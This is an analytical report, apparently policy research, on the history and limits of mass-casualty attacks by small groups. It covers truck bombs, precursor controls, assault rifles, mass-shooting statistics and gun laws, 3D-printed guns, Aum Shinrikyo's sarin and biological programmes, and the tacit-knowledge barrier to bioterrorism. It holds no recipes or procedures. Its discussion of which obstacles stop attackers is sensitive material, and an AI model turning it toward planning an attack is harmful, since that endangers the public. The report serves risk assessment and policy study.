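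Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran, and Terry Nichols had no such organisation behind them. Their truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. It is the worst bombing on record by a couple of individuals using mostly ordinary goods.

Since 1975, the Oklahoma City bombing has been the only bombing by a non-state attacker in the United States to kill ten or more people. In Johnston's list of American attacks, the four bombings that killed between ten and twelve people took place in 1886, 1916, 1917 and 1975.

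The National Academies list has five attempts at large vehicle bombings in North America and Western Europe after 1996. The police stopped three of the plots, at the Canadian border in 1999, in Ontario in 2006 and in Germany in 2007. The fourth bomb failed in Times Square, New York, in 2010. The fifth, built by a single far-right extremist, exploded in Oslo in 2011 and killed eight people. The list covers only high-profile cases, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. A later vehicle bomb, in Nashville in 2020, killed only the bomber, who had broadcast a warning.

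A vehicle bomb requires a lot of material, a place to prepare it, a vehicle, money and usually months of work. Each of these adds a step at which the attacker can fail or attract attention. Building a bomb that works also takes skill. The Times Square bomber had trained with the Pakistani Taliban, and his bomb still didn't work. Would-be bombers who look for help may end up dealing with an informer or an undercover agent. In Portland, Oregon, in 2010, a man tried to set off a vehicle bomb at a Christmas tree lighting, but the bomb was a fake supplied by undercover FBI agents. In the 71 cases where Benda and Doctor know how the bomb was meant to be delivered, the attacker was to carry or place it in person in 55 and use a vehicle in no more than ten.

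Attackers who want to kill many people also have easier options than bombs. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed fourteen people. He had also prepared several bombs, but they caused none of the deaths.

Large bombs do not always kill many people, because some bombers do not want them to. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) exploded four huge vehicle bombs in London and Manchester between 1992 and 1996. It usually telephoned warnings first, and the four bombs killed six people in total.

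### Iraq, Afghanistan and organised groups

While bombings fell in the United States, they rose elsewhere. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, a review of the medical literature, cites an estimate that terrorist use of explosives increased fourfold worldwide between 1999 and 2006, and the resulting injuries eightfold. People in the United States had at least as much access to online instructions as people in Iraq, so access to instructions is a poor explanation for the difference.

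Iraqi insurgents had plenty of military explosives because looters emptied army depots after the 2003 invasion. Their organisations also allowed experienced bomb-makers to teach others, test designs in combat and replace members who died. The Islamic State later had access to university laboratories in Mosul and to trained chemists. By some estimates, improvised bombs caused at least half of American military deaths in both Iraq and Afghanistan. The United Nations recorded 3,774 civilians killed or injured in Afghanistan between August 2021 and May 2023, about three-quarters of them by such bombs.

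War also gives people motives and weakens the police, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of stocks and organisation. Cases from peaceful countries suggest that skill and organisation matter in their own right. In London on 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers with home-made explosives killed 52 people. Two weeks later, another group with much the same intentions attacked the same transport system with similar bombs. This group lived in the same country and had the same access to information, but nobody died because their main charges failed to explode.

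### Do controls on ingredients help?

Governments can try to restrict bomb-making instructions or ingredients. American law does little to restrict the instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, teaching or distributing bomb-making information is a crime only if the person intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a recipient intends to use it for one. Publishing a manual for the general public is legal, mainly because the Constitution protects free speech.

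Most of the recent effort has therefore gone into controlling precursors, the ordinary chemical products that people can turn into explosives. The European Union's first rules took effect in September 2014, and a stricter version has applied since February 2021. Members of the public cannot buy certain chemicals above a set strength without a licence from their government. Businesses must report suspicious purchases, and significant thefts or losses, within 24 hours. The National Academies studied similar measures for American shops, including registers of buyers, licences and bans on sales to the public.

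These controls can deny an attacker the material or expose the attempt to buy it. There is good case evidence that they can expose attempts. In Texas in 2011, a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order to the FBI, which led to the arrest of Khalid Aldawsari, a student who was planning a bombing. In 38 of Benda and Doctor's 110 cases, the suspects had acquired materials but had not got far enough to show how they would deliver a bomb. The authorities thus catch many plotters at the acquisition stage, although much of this is probably due to informers and online surveillance.

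Evidence that controls reduce the number of attacks is much weaker. Bombers used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, in Brussels in 2016 and in Manchester in 2017, all after the first European rules took effect. The Brussels bombs killed 32 people and the Manchester bomb killed 22. These attacks show that the early controls failed to stop determined cells. They are not a fair test of the later, stricter rules, because the first rules were new and countries applied them unevenly. Bombings might have been more common without the rules, but there is no group of similar countries without them to compare.

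The main worry about restricting precursors is that bomb-makers will switch to other ingredients. Britain restricted fertiliser and other precursors in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s, but the IRA adapted to products that remained on sale and was still building fertiliser bombs more than twenty years later. But the IRA had engineers, money and decades to experiment, while a lone attacker who loses access to one ingredient may not know what to use instead. Controls on precursors should therefore work best against the people who rely most on published instructions.

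Attackers can also switch from bombs to other weapons. In Nice in July 2016, a man killed 86 people with a lorry, more than the London bombers of 2005 or any bomber in Western Europe since. A fall in bombings after a new control would therefore show that the control saved lives only if deaths from other weapons did not rise.

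## What did cheap and rapid-firing firearms change?

A home-made bomb can fail at many steps, but a rifle comes ready-made and almost anyone can learn to fire it. Firearms therefore show what happens when a lack of skill no longer holds attackers back. Automatic rifles spread among armed groups from the 1950s. Among civilians, mainly in the United States, the important weapons have been semi-automatic guns, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger.

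### How the AK-47 reached insurgents

Early machine guns strengthened governments. The journalist C. J. Chivers explains in an article for HistoryNet that they were expensive and heavy, needed a crew and often draught animals, and went almost entirely to states. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns lost 48 men and, by estimates from the time, killed more than 10,000. With the AK-47, a Soviet rifle designed in the late 1940s, one person could carry and fire an automatic weapon and bring a few hundred rounds.

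Chivers argues that the rifle became common more because of Soviet policy than because of its design. When Stalin died in 1953, one plant in the Urals was making it. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used weapons to win allies, first giving them finished rifles and later the licences to make their own. China started production in 1956, and North Korea received the technology by 1958. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance founded in 1955, standardised its members' weapons, which led to subsidised factories in five more countries. These planned economies made rifles to meet state targets and produced far more than their armies could use. Several of the countries kept exporting rifles after the alliance collapsed.

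Nobody knows how many exist. Some analysts put the total above 100 million, but Small Arms Survey's *Military Assault Rifles* (2013) concludes that no reliable figure is possible. Small Arms Survey (2007) estimated that 60 to 80 percent of military rifles came from producers who had acquired the technology from someone else, and pointed out that nobody can take back production know-how once it has been passed on.

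Many rifles reached insurgents through government stocks. Idi Amin hoarded them in Uganda until the state lost control of his storehouses, and the rifles went to warlords, criminals and Joseph Kony's army of child soldiers. After 2001, the United States bought tens of thousands for its allies in Afghanistan and Iraq, and many ended up with the people those allies were fighting.

According to Hammes, the AK-47 gave small groups at least equal firepower to government troops at close range. Since insurgents usually choose when a fight starts, equal firepower was a large advantage. Chivers cites a United Nations finding that small arms, mostly assault rifles, were the main weapons in 46 of the 49 major conflicts of the 1990s. We can't infer from this that there would have been fewer wars without the rifle. Afghan rebels fought the Soviet army to a standstill in the 1980s, but they had a superpower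 supplying them as well as the rifle. The rifle's clearest effect was to help armed groups keep fighting a government for years.

### Mass shootings in the United States

American civilians had plenty of guns long before mass shootings became a national concern. The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database* covers attacks since 1966 in which someone shot dead four or more people in public. It excludes attacks connected with robberies, domestic disputes and other crimes. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026), by the database's founders, counts 198 attacks up to 2025, with 1,410 deaths. The average attack killed seven people and the worst killed 60.

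Deaths in these attacks rose from an average of eight a year in the 1970s to 51 a year in 2010–2019, according to the US government's Office of Justice Programs. The population grew by about half over that time, so the risk per person rose roughly fourfold. The database lists 122 deaths in 15 attacks in 2022 and 2023, but only 20 deaths in five attacks in 2024 and 2025.

Access to guns alone does not explain the recent fall, because guns last for decades and the national stock cannot have shrunk much in two years. It also does not fully explain the long rise, since guns were already common in the 1970s. But the choice of weapon did change. Peterson and Densley report that attackers have used assault-style weapons, mostly semi-automatic versions of military rifles, more often over time, and in 60 percent of attacks since 2020.

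The idea of committing a mass shooting also spread. Some attackers study earlier shootings and model their own on them, and 26 percent of the attackers in The Violence Project's data had shown interest in past mass violence. Peterson and Densley also cite research suggesting that attacks cluster in time and that imitation is more likely after a highly publicised one.

These counts depend heavily on the minimum number of deaths required. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) sets no minimum and counts 20 attacks in 2025, with 36 people killed. The Violence Project counts two attacks that year, with eight killed. Of the 25 attacks on its list from the end of March 2021 to the end of 2025, four killed ten or more people, the threshold for a mass-casualty attack.

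### Gun ownership across countries

If access matters, countries with more guns should have more mass shootings. *Public Mass Shooters and Firearms* (Lankford 2016) tested this with a regression on data from 171 countries between 1966 and 2012. Countries with higher gun ownership tended to have more public mass shooters, but homicide and suicide rates showed no such association. The United States had about 5 percent of the world's people and 31 percent of the shooters, according to the American Sociological Association's *U.S. has 5 percent of world's population*. The five countries with the most guns per person were the United States, Yemen, Switzerland, Finland and Serbia, and Portside reports that all five were among the top 15 for shooters per person.

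In *Is the United States an Outlier in Public Mass Shootings?* (2019), the economists John Lott and Carlisle Moody object that Lankford left out nearly all foreign terrorism and most attacks with more than one gunman. When they include these, the American share of shootings becomes very small. Lankford replied in *Confirmation That the United States Has Six Times Its Global Share* (2019) that their count includes massacres by rebel armies and uniformed soldiers. He calculates from their data that the United States had more than six times as many lone attackers as its share of the world's population would predict.

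| Estimate | Years | What it counts | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lankford (2016) | 1966–2012 | Public mass shooters, excluding most foreign terrorism | 31% of shooters |
| Lott and Moody (2019) | 1998–2012 | Includes terrorism and group attacks | Under 3% of attacks, under 1% of shooters |
| Duwe and colleagues (2022) | 1976–2012 | Mass public shootings, adjusted for missing cases | 16–26% of attacks |

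Lankford's narrower definition is better for studying the effect of civilian gun ownership, because a militia that gets its rifles from a foreign government or a looted armoury does not depend on what local civilians own. But Lott and Moody are right that organised groups commit far more of the world's mass shootings than one would expect from the American debate.

Their second criticism is more damaging. After Lankford released one of his datasets, Lott and Moody said in *Brought Into the Open* (2020) that it broke his own definition by including American cases that did not fit and leaving out foreign ones that did. Such errors would inflate the American share. Foreign attacks are also harder to find, particularly those with fewer than ten deaths. Duwe and colleagues tried to correct for the missing cases in *Estimating the Global Prevalence of Mass Public Shootings* (2022). Their estimate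 of the American share is well below Lankford's, but still four to six times the country's share of the world's population.

So the United States is an outlier, though less of one than the 31 percent figure suggests. It is harder to say how much of this is due to guns, because countries with many guns may differ in other ways that matter, including how much attention attackers get. Peterson and Densley report that mass shootings are more common in U.S. states with more guns and looser gun laws. Comparing states avoids some of the differences between countries, but states also differ in ways other than guns.

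Access to firearms seems to affect the number of attacks much more than their size. Jason Silva's *Introducing the Global Mass Shooting Factsheet*, published by the Rockefeller Institute of Government, counts 121 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2025, and 99 in 73 other highly developed countries that together have several times its population. The average attack killed about eight people in both groups. The averages are similar partly because the count excludes organised terrorism and attacks with fewer than four deaths. Lankford found more deaths per shooter abroad, 8.81 against 6.87, but the foreign average would be too high if small foreign attacks are missing from the records.

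### Australia after 1996

Australia's case is closer to an experiment, because its gun laws changed suddenly. In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, the country's governments agreed to ban most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic or pump-action shotguns. They also tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 guns.

Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to 1996, and none in the next 22. The gap ended in May 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family. If the 13 shootings had fallen at random over the 40 years, the chance of all of them landing in the first 18 would be about one in 32,000 (0.45^13). That figure overstates the evidence, because mass shootings cluster and the law came straight after the worst one, but chance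 is still a poor explanation for such a long gap. Other changes in Australian society could explain part of it.

New Zealand is too small for its record to show that Australia's ban had no effect, though critics cite it as a similar country that did not ban these weapons in 1996. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker reported in 2011 that New Zealand had not had a mass shooting since 1997 either. But New Zealand has about a fifth of Australia's population. At Australia's pre-1996 rate per person, it would have been expected to have only about two mass shootings in that period, with about a one-in-ten chance of having none.

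In March 2019, a gunman with legally bought semi-automatic rifles killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns within a month. After the attack, critics of the Australian law could no longer cite New Zealand as their best example, but one attack in a small country does not prove that the law worked.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. They used legally obtained guns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. So the 1996 law did not end mass shootings, though some of its supporters had claimed it did. But it was Australia's deadliest shooting since Port Arthur, almost thirty years earlier, which is consistent with the law having made such attacks rarer.

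*Will new gun laws make Australians safer?* (SBS, 2026) reports that Australians now own more than four million registered guns, a record. A permanently smaller stock of guns therefore cannot explain the long gap after 1996. If the law helped, it probably did so by restricting which guns people could own and who could get a licence.

The federal government passed laws in January 2026 for another buyback and stricter licence checks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026). New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, began its buyback in November. The Queenslander's *'Something has failed'* (2026) reports that a push to repeal some of the new restrictions had already begun in parliament by then. Because such attacks are so rare, it will take many years to tell whether the changes affect them.

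### Do large magazines make attacks deadlier?

A large-capacity magazine, which American laws often define as one holding more than ten rounds, lets a gunman fire for longer before reloading. That gives people less time to escape or stop him. The campaign group Everytown, in *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines*, found that four times as many people were shot in mass shootings involving an assault weapon or a large magazine as in those involving neither. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the equipment, because attackers who want to shoot as many people as possible are more likely to choose it.

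Comparing state laws partly avoids that problem, since attackers do not choose the law. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) reported that laws requiring a permit to own or buy a gun were promising for reducing the number of mass public shootings, and bans on large magazines for reducing the number of victims. We would expect this if permits affect who gets a gun and magazine limits affect what an attacker can do with it.

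The United States also provided a national test when it banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines from 1994 to 2004. Lundberg, Fox and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Public Mass Shootings* that the ban prevented about five attacks in ten years, and that keeping it would have prevented many more by 2022, according to UConn's *Renewing Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Prevented Mass Shootings*. Such estimates depend on an assumption about how the trend would have developed under a different law. Attacks fell in 2024 and 2025 with no national ban in force, so the trend can also change substantially for other reasons.

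RAND has repeatedly reviewed the research on gun policy. Its researcher Andrew Morral told CBS News there was "some limited evidence" that bans on assault weapons and large magazines might reduce mass shootings or the deaths in them. "Limited" ranks below RAND's "moderate" and "supportive" ratings. In January, RAND (2026) published the last scheduled edition of the review, which covers 207 studies. RAND is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides.

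The gun lobby group NRA-ILA (2026) stresses a different RAND finding, that the evidence on whether either ban reduces homicides overall is inconclusive. That finding is weak evidence on mass shootings, because they account for well under one percent of American homicides and even a ban that prevented all of them would barely change the total.

### How many people can a few gunmen kill?

The deadliest shooting by one person appears to be the 2011 attack on the Norwegian island of Utøya, where a man who had just bombed Oslo shot dead 67 people, many of them teenagers who could not get off the island. In Las Vegas in 2017, a gunman firing from a hotel into a concert crowd killed 60. The Christchurch gunman killed 51. These attackers had powerful weapons, time to prepare and large numbers of people who were trapped or in the open. But an attacker can kill dozens of people without a rifle, as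 a student at Virginia Tech did in 2007 when he killed 32 with two pistols.

Small teams have killed more. Three gunmen killed 90 people at the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015, and four killed 148 at Garissa University College in Kenya the same year. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, but it sent thousands of fighters, who used other weapons as well as guns.

A gunman has to keep firing to kill more people, and meanwhile others flee and the police approach. The New Orleans truck attacker also had a semi-automatic rifle, but his gunfire wounded five people and killed nobody before the police shot him dead, according to Schildkraut and colleagues. A future gunman could well kill more people than the gunman at Utøya did, but a catastrophic attack with firearms would require many gunmen, and so an organisation that could recruit and arm them without being stopped.

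### 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer could let someone make a gun at home without going through a shop or a licence check. Designs for a printed pistol have been online since 2013. So far, the best-known attacks linked to printed guns have killed one or two people. In Halle, Germany, in 2019, an attacker failed to get into a synagogue and killed two people nearby. His guns were home-made, some with printed parts, and they jammed repeatedly. In New York in December 2024, a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and police said the man they arrested had a partly printed pistol.

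Insurgents fighting Myanmar's military government also made and used printed guns after the 2021 coup, when they had few other weapons, but they preferred ordinary military rifles once they could get them.

In the United States, someone planning a mass shooting can usually get a more reliable gun more easily than by printing one. Printed guns could matter more in countries with strict gun laws. In Japan, where few civilians own guns, a man used a crude home-made weapon to assassinate the former prime minister Shinzo Abe at close range in 2022. Better printed guns could give attackers in such countries firepower closer to what the laws now prevent them from getting.

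## Why have chemical and biological attacks by small groups stayed rare?

Making a nerve agent or growing a dangerous bacterium takes scientific training, while almost anyone can fire a rifle. But universities have given millions of people that training, and many toxic chemicals are ordinary industrial products. Chemical and biological attacks have stayed rare anyway, which suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the main thing holding attackers back.

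Many people expected chemical and biological attacks by small groups to become more common. In 1995 a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures then predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared has happened.

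### The number of attacks and deaths

START, the consortium behind the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), also keeps a separate database of attacks and plots involving these four kinds of weapon. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an early version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a larger successor with 593 events up to 2024. Fewer than half of these (284) were attacks or attempted attacks, of which about 237 involved chemicals and 28 involved biological agents.

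Only 65 of the 284 attacks definitely killed someone with the agent itself. The known death toll over 35 years is 546, or about 16 a year worldwide, close to the number killed in the New Orleans truck attack. The true toll is probably higher, because START could not establish how many people died in 28 of the attacks.

Chemical and biological attacks are a tiny share of the terrorist attacks in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). Ouvry, a company that makes protective clothing, found 344 chemical attacks among 201,183 terrorist attacks over 49 years, or 0.17 percent. It found 36 biological attacks, about one in 5,600. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019. Many of the chemical attacks were also less serious than the term suggests. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found that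 14 percent involved acid, and its list includes tear gas.

The number of attacks has not grown steadily, even though the internet has made far more information about chemistry and biology available. Binder finds a general decline in events since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Castro-Delgado and colleagues find that chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021.

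The peaks in yearly attacks come from the Japanese cult in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of attacks took place in or around an active insurgency. The count therefore depends much more on what a few armed groups were doing than on how many people had studied chemistry.

These figures mostly leave out poisoners without a political or religious cause, such as whoever killed seven people in the 1982 Tylenol poisonings in Chicago. Some poisoners have killed more people than famous terrorists. In a separate START database of individual attackers going back to 1932, Binder found 12 who each killed at least five people. Together they killed 203, an average of 17. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Killing a dozen people with poison evidently does not require scientific training,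 so a lack of skill can only explain why much larger attacks are rare.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult behind the Tokyo attack, Aum Shinrikyo, made the most ambitious known attempt by a non-state group to build chemical and biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs both weapons programmes from imprisoned members' letters and from interviews with them that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began in 2008. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, and the authorities did not allow recordings. The informants, some of them on death row, were recalling events from 15 to 20 years earlier. The head of the biological programme refused to talk, so the account of that programme is less certain than that of the chemical one.

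Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in 1984. He later renamed himself Shoko Asahara and taught that the end of the world was coming. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts worldwide membership at about 50,000, mostly in Russia, and the cult's assets at more than $1 billion. Full-time members gave Aum everything they owned. Asahara's inner circle included a physicist, a doctor, a chemist and a former graduate student in virology.

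In 1989 the inner circle murdered a member who wanted to leave. Later that year they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, spending about $7 million. Asahara received 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. Danzig and colleagues report that the defeat hardened his belief that ordinary people were not worth saving, and he ordered his scientists to obtain botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison.

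That spring and summer, the cult produced enormous volumes of bacterial culture and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the imperial palace, but nobody outside the cult noticed. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 Aum sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a building it owned in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Aum's biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone.

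The programme failed for several reasons. The cult probably started with harmless material and moved to large-scale production without making sure the product worked. Its home-made sprayers leaked and broke down. It avoided buying better supplies, partly because it feared someone would trace them. Bleek argues that any one of several obstacles would have stopped Aum, so it would probably have failed at a later stage even with a dangerous strain.

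The chemical programme got much further. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, worked largely from published literature and made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin in 1993. Aum's leadership then built a factory to produce sarin in bulk, but it never produced any. About 100 members worked on the plant, and the United Nations later estimated the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. According to one of the prisoners, the men in charge tried to copy a laboratory process at industrial scale without knowing how to run such a project. Aum had to rely on what its chemists could make in the laboratory.

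Aum tried twice in late 1993 to kill the leader of a rival religious movement and failed both times. During the second attempt, the cult's truck caught fire and the sarin poisoned one of the attackers, who needed an antidote to survive. On 27 June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule on a case against it. The wind carried the gas into nearby homes, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. The judges survived. The police focused on one of the victims, who had weedkiller at home, and Aum remained free to try again.

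In January 1995 newspapers reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near one of Aum's sites. The cult then got rid of most of its chemical stock. In March it learned that a police raid was coming and hurriedly made a new batch of sarin, which was about half as potent as the one used in Matsumoto. On 20 March, five members released it on subway trains running near the police headquarters in Tokyo. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020. More than 6,000 sought treatment, but Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred had serious physical injuries.

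The two attacks killed 22 people, about a quarter as many as one man killed with a lorry in Nice. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the failure of such a rich and determined group suggests mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than people assumed. Danzig and colleagues are less reassured, because the cult eventually succeeded after repeated failures. One of its doctors believed it would have been mass-producing sarin within a few years. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, according to Fox News' *Study*.

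Some of Aum's failures came from mistakes that another group could avoid. Asahara gave important jobs to loyal followers rather than to the most competent ones, and the leaders often dropped a project when it became difficult. But any group that wants to stay hidden shares the problem Aum had with secrecy. Aum kept the work within a small circle to protect it, which cut the programmes off from most of the cult's skilled members and from outside experts.

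Aum also had unusual freedom. Japan had no law against making poison gas, and the police were slow to investigate a registered religion. Even so, occasional police attention badly disrupted the cult's weapons programmes. After the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult panicked and dismantled its weapons facilities. A group under closer surveillance would probably have achieved less with the same money.

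### The Rajneeshee poisoning and the anthrax letters

A much poorer group carried out the largest biological attack in American history. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to test a way of keeping voters at home during a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) presents it as a warning that a small, motivated organisation can threaten the public with few resources.

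That is fair as far as illness goes, but salmonella rarely kills healthy adults, and the group did not need it to. A greater worry is that databases may be missing other small biological attacks that were mistaken for natural outbreaks. Health officials at first blamed this outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth came out only about a year later, after the guru fell out with his senior aides and accused them. An attack that killed hundreds would be much harder to overlook.

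The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, in which only the letters killed anyone. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

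If the FBI was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had almost everything Aum Shinrikyo lacked: dangerous material, a proper laboratory and decades of experience. The letters killed five people, but that probably understates what such a person could do. Some letters named the disease or told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the attacker was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

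Thousands of scientists have worked with dangerous pathogens since the 1970s, and the 2001 anthrax letters are the only lethal attack in that period that investigators have attributed to one of them. Binder likewise concludes that sophisticated biological agents turn up only in very rare criminal cases involving insiders. These scientists have the skills to attack, but most do not want to, and their laboratories select and supervise them. If new technology gave the general public the same abilities, people's reluctance to kill would still offer some protection, but no laboratory would be selecting or supervising them.

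### Chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria

Insurgents have had more freedom to operate than a commune or a lone scientist. In 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine, a common industrial chemical, to a series of truck bombs. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the campaign faded within months.

Its successor, Islamic State, governed several million people and controlled the university laboratories in Mosul. It used chlorine and also made its own mustard agent, a blistering poison first used in the First World War. Manufacturing a chemical weapon was a real technical step beyond diverting an industrial product like chlorine. But the mustard agent was crude and injured many more people than it killed. American forces also hunted the group's weapons specialists, and it lost Mosul in 2017. Islamic State killed thousands with guns and ordinary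 explosives, so the chemical programme added little to its ability to kill.

Binder thinks researchers have paid too little attention to insurgents, whose use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. Having to hide from the police hampered Aum more than anything else, but insurgents who hold territory can work for months without hiding. The Islamic State case suggests that holding territory is enough to let a group produce a chemical weapon, but not one that kills more people than a truck bomb.

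Chemical and biological attacks have probably stayed rare partly because easier weapons are available. Of 32 plots in START's database that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Britain in 2016, a couple gave up on ricin, a plant toxin, and turned to explosives. In Sydney in 2017, plotters taking orders from an Islamic State controller in Syria dropped a chemical plan and tried to get a bomb onto an aircraft. When that failed, they went back to chemicals before the police caught them. Other bombers may have considered poison and dropped the idea without anyone finding out.

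Plots continue, and some involve people with scientific training. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing ricin for an attack. In START's data, every biological attack since 2011 used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and cannot multiply or spread from person to person.

### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

The best-known explanation for why biological attacks are rare is that the work depends on tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel developed this explanation by interviewing scientists and studying how weapons programmes worked in practice. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that even governments struggled. When the Soviet Union set up a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it sent detailed documents and experienced staff, but the plant still took years to get going. She also stresses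 organisation, because practical skill often belongs to a long-standing team and is lost when the team breaks up.

Vogel makes a similar point about modern biotechnology. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many commentators concluded that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that the experiment relied on a step that other skilled scientists struggled to reproduce from written instructions.

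Danzig and colleagues think the explanation fits Aum, and that it applies more strongly to biology than to chemistry. They compare growing microorganisms to learning a sport or a foreign language. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow written instructions. Aum's chemist managed to work from the literature, but the head of its biological programme, who had studied viruses, failed with bacteria.

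Aum's failure suggests that skill matters, but its biologists also had poor materials, bad equipment and impatient leaders, so we can't tell how much better they would have done with more skill alone. Government weapons programs are an imperfect guide for a different reason. Armies wanted weapons that they could store for years and use reliably on a battlefield, while a terrorist could settle for much less. The Rajneeshees, for example, needed only a nurse and a small laboratory to make hundreds of people ill.

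Another objection is that attackers may soon need less skill of their own. Danzig himself warned that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology had raised the risk from small groups. Someone who buys a service does not need the supplier's tacit knowledge, and companies now make DNA to order while contract laboratories run experiments for clients. Commercial kits replace procedures that once took months to learn. Videos can show hand movements that a written protocol leaves out, and researchers have begun testing whether AI can coach novices through laboratory work.

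Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley reply that new methods require new practical skills, and that someone still has to make the purchased parts work together. Suppliers can also report suspicious orders, as a chemical company did with Khalid Aldawsari, the student arrested in Texas. But this works only if suppliers check their customers, and a group with a plausible business may pass the checks.

Successful attacks have not become more common, but skill could still be becoming less important, because several obstacles in a row can hide a great deal of progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four independent obstacles, each of which stops 95 percent of the attackers who reach it, and that ten groups try each year. On average, one attack would succeed every 16,000 years. If one obstacle disappeared entirely, successes would become 20 times more frequent, but there would still be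 only one every 800 years, too few to reveal the change.

| Obstacles remaining | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 16,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 800 years |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 40 years |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 2 years |

Removing the first two obstacles would make success 400 times more likely, but there would still be about a 40 percent chance of no successful attack in 35 years. Removing the third as well would lead to one successful attack every two years on average. Real obstacles are more complicated, and some may be impossible for nearly everyone to overcome. But if Bleek is right that Aum faced several obstacles that could each have stopped it, we should expect to learn very little from the number of attacks about how fast those obstacles are becoming easier to overcome. We would learn more from testing what novices can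 do at each step.

### Contagious diseases

Sarin, chlorine and anthrax harm almost nobody beyond the people exposed to the release itself, so their record is a poor guide to the worst biological attacks. To kill twice as many people, an attacker generally has to deliver about twice as much, or deliver it more effectively. Production and delivery therefore limit the death toll, and Aum had the most trouble with these stages.

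A contagious disease can escape this limit. Whether it does depends mostly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below one, the outbreak shrinks. With an R of 0.5, for example, 100 initial infections lead to about 200 in total, so the size of the release still matters. If R is above one, the outbreak can grow without further action by the attacker. With an R of 2, one infection leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission and about a million in the twentieth.

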